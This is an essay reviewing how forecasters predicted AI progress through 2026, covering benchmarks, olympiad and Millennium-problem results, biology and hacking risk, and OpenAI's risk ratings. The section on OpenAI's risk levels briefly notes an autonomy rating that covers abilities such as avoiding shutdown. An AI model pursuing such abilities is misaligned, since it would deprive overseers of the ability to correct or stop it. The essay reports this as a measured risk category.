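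Panel members receive new questions every month, along with background information and past values. For many questions they give a 25th and a 75th percentile as well as a median. They explain their reasoning, and they earn more if their forecasts are accurate. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

The headline figures are medians of the forecasters' individual medians, so they hide a lot of disagreement. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the total variation in the forecasts comes from differences between forecasters and half from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

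### FrontierMath

Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and predicted that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected less. The record reached 40% by the end of 2025, already above his forecast for the end of 2026, and 94% by September 2026, close to his forecast for 2030.

The median expert expected 75% in 2030 and the median member of the public expected 50%, according to Murphy and colleagues. Only 23% of the experts gave a median forecast of 90% or more. Superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts across the first three surveys but expected slightly less progress.

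At the end of 2025, a forecaster could instead have drawn a straight line through the two obvious data points, 24% for o3 in December 2024 and 40.7% a year later. Adding another 16.7 points gives a forecast of 57% for the end of 2026.

A straight line through benchmark scores eventually passes 100%, so many forecasters prefer the log-odds scale. The odds are the share of problems solved divided by the share not solved, and on a straight log-odds line they change by the same factor every year. At 24% the odds are 0.24/0.76, or 0.316. At 40.7% they are 0.686, which is 2.17 times as high. Another year at that rate gives odds of 0.686 × 2.17 = 1.49, which is a score of 1.49/2.49, or 60%.

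Both projections are more than 30 points below the score that models reached in September. The starting point explains part of the gap. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that o3 scored only 18.7% in the tests that produced the 40.7%. A forecaster could date o3's score to the model's announcement or to its public release in April 2025.

| Starting point | Straight line | Log-odds line |
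|---|---|---|
| 24%, December 2024 | 57% | 60% |
| 18.7%, December 2024 | 63% | 67% |
| 18.7%, April 2025 | 74% | 78% |

Every version of the forecast is too low, although changing the starting point moves it by up to 18 points and switching between the two kinds of line moves it by only three or four.

### Do the scores cover the same problems?

FrontierMath now has four tiers of difficulty, and Epoch AI reports the hardest, Tier 4, separately. The 40.7% covers Tiers 1–3, like the 40.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The 24% comes from a different but overlapping set of 180 early problems, which OpenAI used before Epoch AI had completed the 300 problems of Tiers 1–3.

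Epoch AI made a much larger change on 12 June 2026, when it released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems across all four tiers. In Tiers 1–3 it corrected 123 problems and removed five, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The 40.7% figure dates from before this revision and the 94% figure from after it.

Correcting a benchmark problem can raise a model's score without any improvement in the model. For example, a correct solution gets no credit while the answer key is wrong. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page of test results, lists 67% for the model on what appears to be the revised Tiers 1–3. If that score is for the revised version, the same model gained about 27 points, mostly or entirely because the test had changed.

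A forecaster who started from 67% and applied 2025's growth rate would have predicted 84% with the straight line and 82% with the log-odds line. Both are still too low, but by 10 to 12 points instead of more than 30. The faulty problems probably also made progress in 2025 look slower than it was, because they limited the maximum score.

The revision also makes the panel's 2030 forecasts harder to judge. If no model could have earned credit on any of the 128 problems that Epoch AI later corrected or removed, the highest possible score on the old version would have been 57%. The real limit was probably higher, since some errors were presumably minor, but an expert who predicted 75% might unknowingly have been predicting a nearly perfect score. Todd's 32% doesn't have this problem, because models beat it on the old version.

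### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems and adds new ones over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts that LEAP collected between 20 November and 20 December 2025 for the benchmark's hard problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Todd expected 23% at the end of 2026, well above the average of the experts, the superforecasters and the public.

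Soon after the survey closed, the institute learned that GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, a result the median expert had expected to take five years. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025.

The two figures might differ because the test is so small. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A score of 53% on that set would mean eight solved problems. The best earlier models had each solved one, so the median forecast of 14% meant about one more solved problem in a year.

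Luck matters with so few problems. A model that typically solves 14% of such problems would get five or more out of 15 right about one time in twenty, and a lucky score is more likely here because the forecast was about the best result from any model. Eight out of 15 would be very hard to explain by luck. The reader also noted that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 had added only two to the total. This is a good reason not to treat the jump from 7% to 33% as a fivefold improvement in programming ability, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate, because the forecast was about the score.

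### Time horizons

A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes four times out of five. It is shorter than the 50% horizon, because models are more reliable on shorter tasks. When LEAP's eighth survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% horizon on record was 1.5 hours.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, when Anthropic announced the model.

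Getting from 1.5 hours to 3.4 in the remaining 8.4 months of the year requires a doubling time of about seven months, which was METR's original estimate. The later estimate of about three and a half months, based on recent models alone, would have given almost eight hours. Todd forecast six hours, with a range of about five to nine, and in October he considered that forecast on track.

The experts and superforecasters had therefore predicted that progress would roughly follow the older trend, starting from an old measurement. Mythos Preview already existed when the survey opened, but METR had not yet published its score. Respondents to the AI Digest survey had also relied on outdated figures for Cybench and revenue.

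The panel's longer-term forecasts implied even slower growth. The median expert expected a model to reach an 80% horizon of eight hours in 2030, the median superforecaster in 2028 and the median member of the public in 2037. If the horizon were 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 and kept doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in September 2027. The experts must have expected growth to slow sharply soon after 2026, or answered the two questions without comparing them.

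Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on this question, the reverse of the usual pattern in LEAP and in the 2022 tournament. Since the first survey, they had also raised their expectations of AI's eventual impact on society about twice as much as the experts had.

### Cotra's forecasts

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra published forecasts for the year in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for METR's 50% horizon was 24 hours, up from 4 hours and 49 minutes. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th was about 40, although she doubted that METR could measure a horizon that long.

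The horizon would reach 15 hours by the end of the year if it doubled every seven months, and 47 hours if it doubled every three and a half months. Cotra's range ran from METR's original trend to a little below the more recent one. By early March she thought the median was clearly too low.

She predicted a best score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. She started from the record of 154 and added 15.5 points, a year's growth at the faster pace that had begun in 2024. Epoch AI now lists a best score of 173, so her forecast was about four points too low.

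Cotra then used the index to forecast individual benchmarks. An index score of 169 corresponded to about 85% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, which she lowered to about 80% because progress usually slows near the top. Her forecast was far closer to 94% than the one given by a line through FrontierMath's own two scores. An index that combines 37 benchmarks gives a steadier trend than a single benchmark, and it can show how scores rose on tests that models have nearly completed. However, her forecast may have benefited from the June revision. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported a record of 50% on the old version, and a stronger model might not have reached 80% on that version.

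### Ten tasks

Cotra also described ten tasks that she thought no AI could do in January. She gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of the five easier tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of the five harder ones. If her probabilities were right, AI would be expected to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones. She assessed AI's progress on the tasks as of 13 August in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

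| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Achieved | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2, a card game | Not achieved |
| Logistics | Organize a child's birthday party for about 20 guests | Unclear | Organize a wedding for 100 guests | Far from achieved |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Close | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not achieved |
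| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably achieved | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure or an outstanding visual novel | Not achieved |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Achieved | Write a paper that a top journal or conference could publish | Ambiguous |

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May after about 112,000 steps over several months, and Claude Fable finished a related game in June in about 50 hours. In Slay the Spire, AI agents won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty and none of 21 at a higher one. The agents used software written specifically for the game, which Cotra's question ruled out.

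Cotra thought AI could probably handle every component of organizing a birthday party, but she could find no documented case of an AI doing the whole job. She consulted two models about whether it had happened unreported. Fable's answer suggested that it had, but she agreed with GPT-5.6 Sol's answer that it probably had not. She was much more confident that no AI had organized a wedding, because there is an obvious market for the service and she would have heard about the first one. Unreliability and poor judgment would also matter far more in a project that long.

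She judged that AI had beaten the spirit of her forecast about the journal paper, because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics and AI had by then settled more than a dozen open questions. Several people replied that AI agents still could not explain their results well enough to write the paper unaided.

Cotra concluded that AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The table supports a modest version of that claim. About three-fifths of the way through the forecast period, AI had certainly done two of the five easier tasks and probably one more, and she had expected four by December. Ten tasks are too few to estimate a speed precisely. Cotra also noted that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most real work. When she made the forecasts, people whose opinion she respected told her the numbers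 were probably somewhat too optimistic.

### FrontierMath Tier 4 in the AI Digest survey

AI Digest repeated its survey for 2026 and included a question about the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, whose problems can take professional mathematicians weeks. Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, has a market on the same question, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*. In May 2026 its prices implied a median forecast of about 68% and a 4% chance of a score of at least 90%.

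OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% in September. Epoch AI lists a best score of 100%. The traders were forecasting about seven months ahead and knew about Mythos Preview, so they had much better information than the LEAP panel in 2025. They still gave the outcome very little chance.

Epoch AI had also revised Tier 4 in June, correcting 12 of the 50 problems and removing seven, which may have raised scores there too. Under the market's rules, if Epoch AI released a new version of comparable difficulty, the result on that version would decide the question. A trader who read the rules could have allowed for an easier or clearer test.

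### The objection that the tests keep changing

Costa reviewed the public evidence up to 12 August 2026 and argued that scores from different dates often do not form a single series, because the test version, tools, computation and judge change along with the model. FrontierMath is an example of all these changes except the change of judge. Epoch AI now lets a model run Python code and use up to a million tokens on each problem, so a score also depends on how much of that allowance the tester uses.

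Costa also found that the evidence comes from very few sources. Of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit, 52 came from METR's time horizon programme. If METR's tasks suit the way companies train their models, all 52 will overstate progress, and collecting more measurements from the programme won't reveal the error. Checking how a new version of a test relates to the old one is also difficult. Costa had seven models with scores on both versions of METR's tasks, which is only enough to reliably detect a distortion of about 25%. Detecting a 10% distortion would take about 31 models.

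OpenAI's access to most of the FrontierMath solutions is another reason to doubt that scores are comparable. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the old Tiers 1–3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. These results are some evidence against a large unfair advantage, but the groups were too small to rule out a moderate one.

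Given this objection, the rise from 40.7% to 94% overstates a year's progress in mathematics, perhaps by half, but the forecasts were still too low. Todd's FrontierMath forecast was too low even for the version he had in mind, and so were the forecasts for the hard programming problems and for the time horizon, which METR measures on software tasks unrelated to FrontierMath.

Costa concludes that a forecast should specify the test version, the tools and the computation allowed, and explain how to connect an old version with a new one. The Tier 4 market's rules included one sentence explaining how to connect the versions.

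### Questions still open on 6 December 2026

Most of these questions close on 31 December. The final 80% time horizon will show whether Todd's forecast of six hours was about right. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours for the 50% horizon may be impossible to grade exactly, because METR needed new tasks to measure anything that long. In August, she judged that the wedding, the festival film, the card game and the ambitious game design were still beyond AI, and she was still undecided about the birthday party and the short film. She also gave a 10% chance that AI could almost fully take over research at the leading AI company by the end of the year.

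The accuracy of the revenue forecasts depends on December's sales. Cotra predicted $110 billion in annualized revenue for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined, and Todd predicted $225 billion for the frontier companies. LEAP's superforecasters had expected $90 billion from OpenAI and Anthropic, a total the two companies passed by July. Todd thinks revenue may be the one subject he was too optimistic about.

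The panel's errors on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro can grow but not shrink in the remaining weeks, because the forecasts are for the best score reached by the deadline, and that score cannot go down.

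## Olympiad gold and open mathematical problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. They write proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard. In *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, Willison quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who reported that the company's model worked under the contestants' rules, without tools or the internet. The model solved five of the six problems and scored 35 out of 42 points.

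In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given gold by that date a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6%. It was both groups' worst AI forecast. Across the tournament's four AI questions, superforecasters gave what actually happened an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

### Christiano against Yudkowsky

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued for years about how abruptly AI would advance. The olympiad was one of the few near-term events they found on which they disagreed, and they bet on it, staking reputation instead of money. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, put an 8% chance on an AI winning gold at any of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and 4% on an AI solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had given gold at least a 16% chance.

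Christiano described his estimate as an intuition about a field he had never worked in. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and few people had invested in automated theorem proving. He had started with a lower estimate and raised it after looking up old problems and medal thresholds. Problems 1 and 4 are often nearly mechanical, four solved problems are sometimes enough for gold, and an AI would have four chances to get an easy year.

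A commenter who had served on the jury of a harder contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, thought he should have taken this reasoning further. Software could probably already solve most geometry problems once somebody had translated them into algebra, and two such problems in one year would be worth 14 points. The commenter thought AI would more likely than not be able to solve the easier combinatorics problems by 2024. Gold would then require only one more problem of medium difficulty. A specialized program might have scored 35 points on the 2015 paper, even with no chance of solving problem 6.

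OpenAI's model scored 35 points in 2025, and every model failed problem 6. The commenter understood the contest very well but expected a different kind of machine to win it. OpenAI's model was a general language model that wrote its proofs in words, and Wei stressed that the method was not specific to the task.

The table grades the forecasts with the logarithmic score in bits. Each halving of the probability given to the outcome costs one more bit.

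| Forecaster | Chance of gold by 2025 | Penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| Christiano | 8% | 3.6 |
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 2.6 |
| Another commenter on the bet | 30% | 1.7 |
| Traders on Manifold, in the market's early days | 40% to 58% | 1.3 to 0.8 |

Yudkowsky therefore beat Christiano by one bit, though he too thought gold was unlikely. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. The Manifold price looks like the best forecast, but it came from play money in a new market, and traders complained that a bet would tie up their funds for years.

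Christiano also wrote down beforehand how losing the bet would change his views. He would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and put more weight on an abrupt takeoff. Few forecasters commit to such updates in advance, and his doing so makes the bet more informative than a single yes-or-no result usually is.

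### The Metaculus date and the perfect scores

Metaculus' question *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* opened in March 2021. When Minerva raised the record on MATH to 50% in mid-2022, a commenter on the Hypermind results was surprised at how little the forecast date for olympiad gold had moved. After 281 people had forecast, the median was July 2026, with half of the probability between March 2025 and October 2028. Gold in July 2025 falls within that range. But these forecasters could keep revising, and they probably knew about much better models than the tournament's participants did in 2022. An AI had reached the silver-medal standard in July 2024.

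The 2025 results don't resolve the Metaculus question, because it requires an open-source AI and the winning models were closed. The estimate from 296 forecasters was 15 August 2026. Yudkowsky had objected to the same requirement in the challenge he and Christiano were discussing, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle". *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* records a wager on terms similar to those on Metaculus, but without that requirement.

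Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence that several AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the July 2026 Olympiad in Shanghai. She had given AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem. By January 2026, models had already solved all but the hardest of the 2025 problems, so she could base her forecast on a recent, similar result, which forecasters in 2022 didn't have.

### Forecasts for the Millennium problems

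In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven famous problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. By the end of 2025, mathematicians had solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture.

AI researchers expected AI to need decades to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a large survey of researchers that ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the typical respondent in the 2023 round expected AI to take 27 years to solve such a problem, for example a Millennium problem. In December 2024, the median forecast from more than 1,000 researchers was 30 years, or about 2054. The forecast date had moved slightly later even though OpenAI released o1 between the two rounds.

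| Forecast | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher survey, 2023 | AI solves a problem of the Millennium kind | About 2050 |
| Researcher survey, 2024 | The same | About 2054 |
| Metaculus, question opened October 2024 | AI solves a Millennium problem independently and a journal publishes the proof | December 2035 |
| Expert panel of Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | AI solves one or substantially assists | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
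| Todd | AI solves one | 7% by December 2027 |

The Metaculus median came from only 17 forecasters, who answered *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). They put about a quarter of their probability on dates before 2030, so what happened in 2026 surprised them much less than their median suggests. The survey medians don't show how much probability the researchers gave to an early solution.

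Forecasters did well on a shorter-term Metaculus question, clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*. The 73 participants gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025. The first solution came 14 months after that deadline.

### Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down in finite time, with the speed somewhere in the fluid growing without limit. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* gave a proof that it can. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

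OpenAI had not predicted this even a week earlier. Its new model had been in training since late August. On 1 September the company heard rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems, and tried the model on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

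*10000个AI分身88小时攻下千禧难题！奥特曼两夜没睡，却不领100万奖金* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the run. Nearly 100 copies of the model, working as agents, first solved a related problem about the simpler Euler equations in around 50 hours. OpenAI took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target and moved the agents working on other problems to it. About 10,000 agents worked at once and had the proof 88 hours after the start. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost at roughly $10 million.

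The rumours stemmed from the work of Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, who had spent nearly a year on closely related problems with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI says its researchers and agents did not see the pair's unpublished work. But the two mathematicians had used OpenAI's products, and the company concedes that records of that use, stripped of identifying details, may have gone into improving its models. The result is therefore slightly weaker evidence of what AI can do without any human lead than the headline suggests.

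On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof is correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library, a statement experts had already vetted. Several separate programs checked the proof itself. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that on the day of the Riemann announcement, Alpöge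 and Buckmaster also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) lists seven problems. Three remain entirely open: P versus NP, the Hodge conjecture, and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. AI has solved half of a fourth, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics, but the other half, the "mass gap", is still open.

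If solutions arrived independently at a steady rate, a 10% chance of at least one by the end of 2027 would imply only about a 0.5% chance of two or more. AI produced two complete solutions in under three months. But both resulted from better models, so they were not independent and count as little more than one forecasting error.

The wording of the questions also matters. Alpöge guided Claude for months, which counts for the expert panel's question because that question includes substantial assistance, but probably not for the Metaculus question, which requires the AI to operate independently. The Metaculus question also requires publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so its forecasters were partly predicting how fast journals work. The Clay prize takes longer still. According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), a solution must appear in a journal or similar outlet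 and then win broad acceptance over at least two years.

### Known answers and new results

Todd explains his 7% by saying that he had not expected models to come close to the maximum on FrontierMath so soon, and that he had thought there might be a larger gap between hard problems with known answers and work that needs a new insight.

That was a sensible expectation. Somebody has already solved every FrontierMath problem, so existing methods must be enough. Olympiad problems can be even more familiar. Commenters on the $500 bet described medalists who had read dozens of problem books, and thought that contestants probably meet problems close to ones they have seen. Existing methods may not be enough for an open problem, and many good mathematicians have already failed to solve the famous ones.

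Researchers in the 2023 survey expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems that a top journal would publish, and only five more to solve a Millennium problem.

That wait was short. By August 2026, AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions. In October, OpenAI reported 372 results that solved or substantially advanced open problems, almost all from a single agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). Many of those problems were probably open because few people had worked on them, rather than because they needed a new theory.

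The famous problems took more computation or expert help than ordinary benchmark problems. OpenAI's agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on Navier–Stokes, about 130,000 times the one million tokens that Epoch AI allows for a FrontierMath problem. Riemann took months of expert guidance. Companies could provide these resources by spending money or adding a good mathematician, but forecasts based on ordinary benchmark runs didn't account for either.

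### Why mathematics moved first

In August 2026 Cotra judged that AI was clearly well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics and roughly on track in logistics and video. The usual explanation is that computers can check mathematical answers, which suits reinforcement learning. The program Lean can also check whole proofs, but no such program can grade logistics work such as a wedding plan.

Checking also stops errors from accumulating. If a model gets each step of a 1,000-step proof right 99.9% of the time, the whole proof will be correct only 37% of the time. But if a checker rejects each bad step and the model tries again, a proof can grow to almost any length, even 17 million lines, and still be trusted.

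However, the public record only partly supports this explanation. OpenAI's olympiad model wrote its proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check with certainty. On Navier–Stokes, the agents found the argument first, and GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. Automatic checking may have mattered a great deal during training, but OpenAI has not published how it trained either model.

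Money and attention are also part of the explanation. Christiano noted in 2022 that investment in theorem proving was low, so progress could be quick if someone started paying for it. OpenAI later spent millions of dollars on one theorem. Cotra suspects that agents might already manage a child's birthday party if someone put in more effort and spent more on computation than the party is worth.

### Did the optimists have a method?

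Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted the progress on open problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy", but it proved correct. Todd reports no probability or calculation behind the forecast, so this one success doesn't show whether Schmidt had a good method or only a general expectation that AI would do everything soon.

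The olympiad forecasts show people's reasoning more clearly. Asked to explain the number, the commenter who had said 30% called it "just an intuition" that the problem would be easier than most people thought. Yudkowsky said he would have to think more before saying how far above 16% he would go. The former jury member broke the contest down and asked which problems a machine could already solve. This analysis correctly implied that winning gold was much easier than solving the hardest problem. Christiano replied that the argument was quite plausible but did not change his 8% forecast.

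No one appears to have published a similar breakdown for the Millennium problems. It would have been much harder to make, because nobody knew what steps a solution would need.

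## Biology and hacking skills

Developers and governments need time to prepare safeguards before a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended software. A forecast that puts such a capability five years too late can leave them no time. Forecasters put models' success on a virology test roughly five years too late, but they overestimated what models could do in a real laboratory.

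### The virology forecast

The Virology Capabilities Test measures how well a person or model can troubleshoot laboratory procedures. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virology experts wrote and reviewed its 279 questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material, and experts averaged 21.1% on the 107 questions that don't require images. TIME reported that virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% in their own areas of expertise, while o3 scored 43.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%.

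Some months before o3's result, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on this test. Matching the best team is harder than beating the average virologist. If three virologists each knew the answers to a random 22% of the questions, and their team always recognized a correct answer, the team would score about 53%, more than o3 did.

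In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected AI to match the best team only after 2030. The researchers then worked with SecureBio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, to measure how well such teams do, and found that o3 had matched the best one by April 2025. They made this measurement in the months after the survey, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, so respondents hadn't overlooked a published result. By the time the institute published the forecast, however, o3 had already matched the best team.

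Most of the experts had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. Those qualifications don't show how closely they followed language models, though, and most of the generalist forecasters also expected slower progress than occurred.

The experts did think the capability mattered. Their median forecast for the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team in a test in early 2026. The 0.3% averages over futures with and without the capability, so even if the risk without it were zero, the experts' implied chance of AI having it would be at most roughly 0.3/1.5, or 20%. Group medians need not be as consistent as one person's forecasts, but the calculation agrees with the late dates.

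In a separate scenario, AI had given half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill. The experts put the yearly risk in that case at 1.25%. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if companies made their safeguards hard to bypass and the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. If these measures had been planned around a 2030 date, they would have been late.

### Beginners in a laboratory

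A model can answer troubleshooting questions well without being much help to a beginner in the lab. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, tested this in mid-2025 with a randomized trial of 153 novices. They had eight weeks to complete three core tasks in molecular biology. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use several language models, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed.

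Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict what share of each group would complete all three tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median forecasts in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
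| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two actual results was not statistically significant. About five people succeeded in the internet group and four in the language-model group, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Still, chance is unlikely to explain why the forecasts were too high. If the true success rate with language models had been 16%, as the superforecasters expected, a group of that size would have produced four or fewer successes less than 1% of the time.

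Virologists made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they underestimated how hard their own routine work is for a beginner. The groups of forecasters were small, so their ranking is uncertain. The forecasts for 2025 were far too high, but after learning the results, the forecasters expected slow progress. They predicted a success rate with language models of 7% if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

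### OpenAI's risk levels

Under its 2023 safety framework, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk. Respondents to the AI Digest survey, which closed in January 2025, estimated the probability that each rating would rise during the year. Epoch AI lists the median estimates.

| Risk area | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
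| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | OpenAI dropped the category |

The cybersecurity and autonomy ratings rose within months. Deep research, an OpenAI research agent, reached medium on cybersecurity, and o3-mini reached medium on autonomy, which covered abilities such as self-improvement and avoiding shutdown. Both categories depend heavily on coding and computer use, which respondents expected to improve quickly.

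A model could earn a high rating for biological and chemical risk by enabling an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or by giving someone with basic training enough help to create any threat in the category. Many respondents focused on the first criterion and argued that new threats would be too hard for models. Epoch AI thinks they were right about that, but meeting the second criterion was enough, and these respondents didn't expect models to give beginners meaningful help. Some may also have expected OpenAI to avoid reporting a high rating.

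The high rating depended as much on OpenAI's caution as on the models' ability. In July 2025 the company applied it to ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent system card* describes this as a precaution and says the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) reported that the rating brought extra safeguards, including expert review of requests that OpenAI's systems flagged. A respondent could therefore have judged the models correctly and still made a wrong forecast by assuming that OpenAI would wait for proof.

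Epoch AI concludes that respondents underestimated how much models could help with biology, and cites the virology forecast as a similar underestimate. But the virology study compared test scores, and in the trial that measured how much models helped beginners, forecasters had expected too much help. Later models may have been more useful, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, met the condition for a high rating.

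The question almost went unresolved because OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a separate list. In May, Binksmith and colleagues expected to mark the question ambiguous, but the organizers eventually counted it as a yes. With the question included, the three forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Without it, the average is 0.14. Nine forecasters gave the same event a 40% chance on Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024).

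### OpenAI's own predictions

Developers know more about their next models than any survey respondent, and their safety plans depend on that knowledge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires extra safeguards during the development of models that the company forecasts will reach the critical level. It also commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. But the framework gives no dates or probabilities for these forecasts.

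OpenAI has published looser predictions elsewhere. In early 2025, it wrote in the deep research system card that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to cross the high threshold "in the near future". On 18 June, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) predicted that upcoming models would reach the high threshold. A month later, OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent as high.

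OpenAI's prediction was correct and more useful than the survey's 30%, but it was also much easier to make. OpenAI runs its biology tests while models are still in training, so it may already have seen early results for ChatGPT agent, and it decided the rating itself. It also named neither a model nor a date, so the prediction would have been hard to prove wrong within any set period.

The company's warning about hacking was vaguer. In *Strengthening cyber resilience* (December 2025), OpenAI wrote that it was planning as though each new model could reach the "high" level of cybersecurity capability. A model at that level could, for example, write working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws their makers didn't know about. As evidence, OpenAI cited scores on hacking-competition tasks, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, as Axios reported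 in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The later model was a specialized coding version, so part of the increase may reflect specialization rather than general progress.

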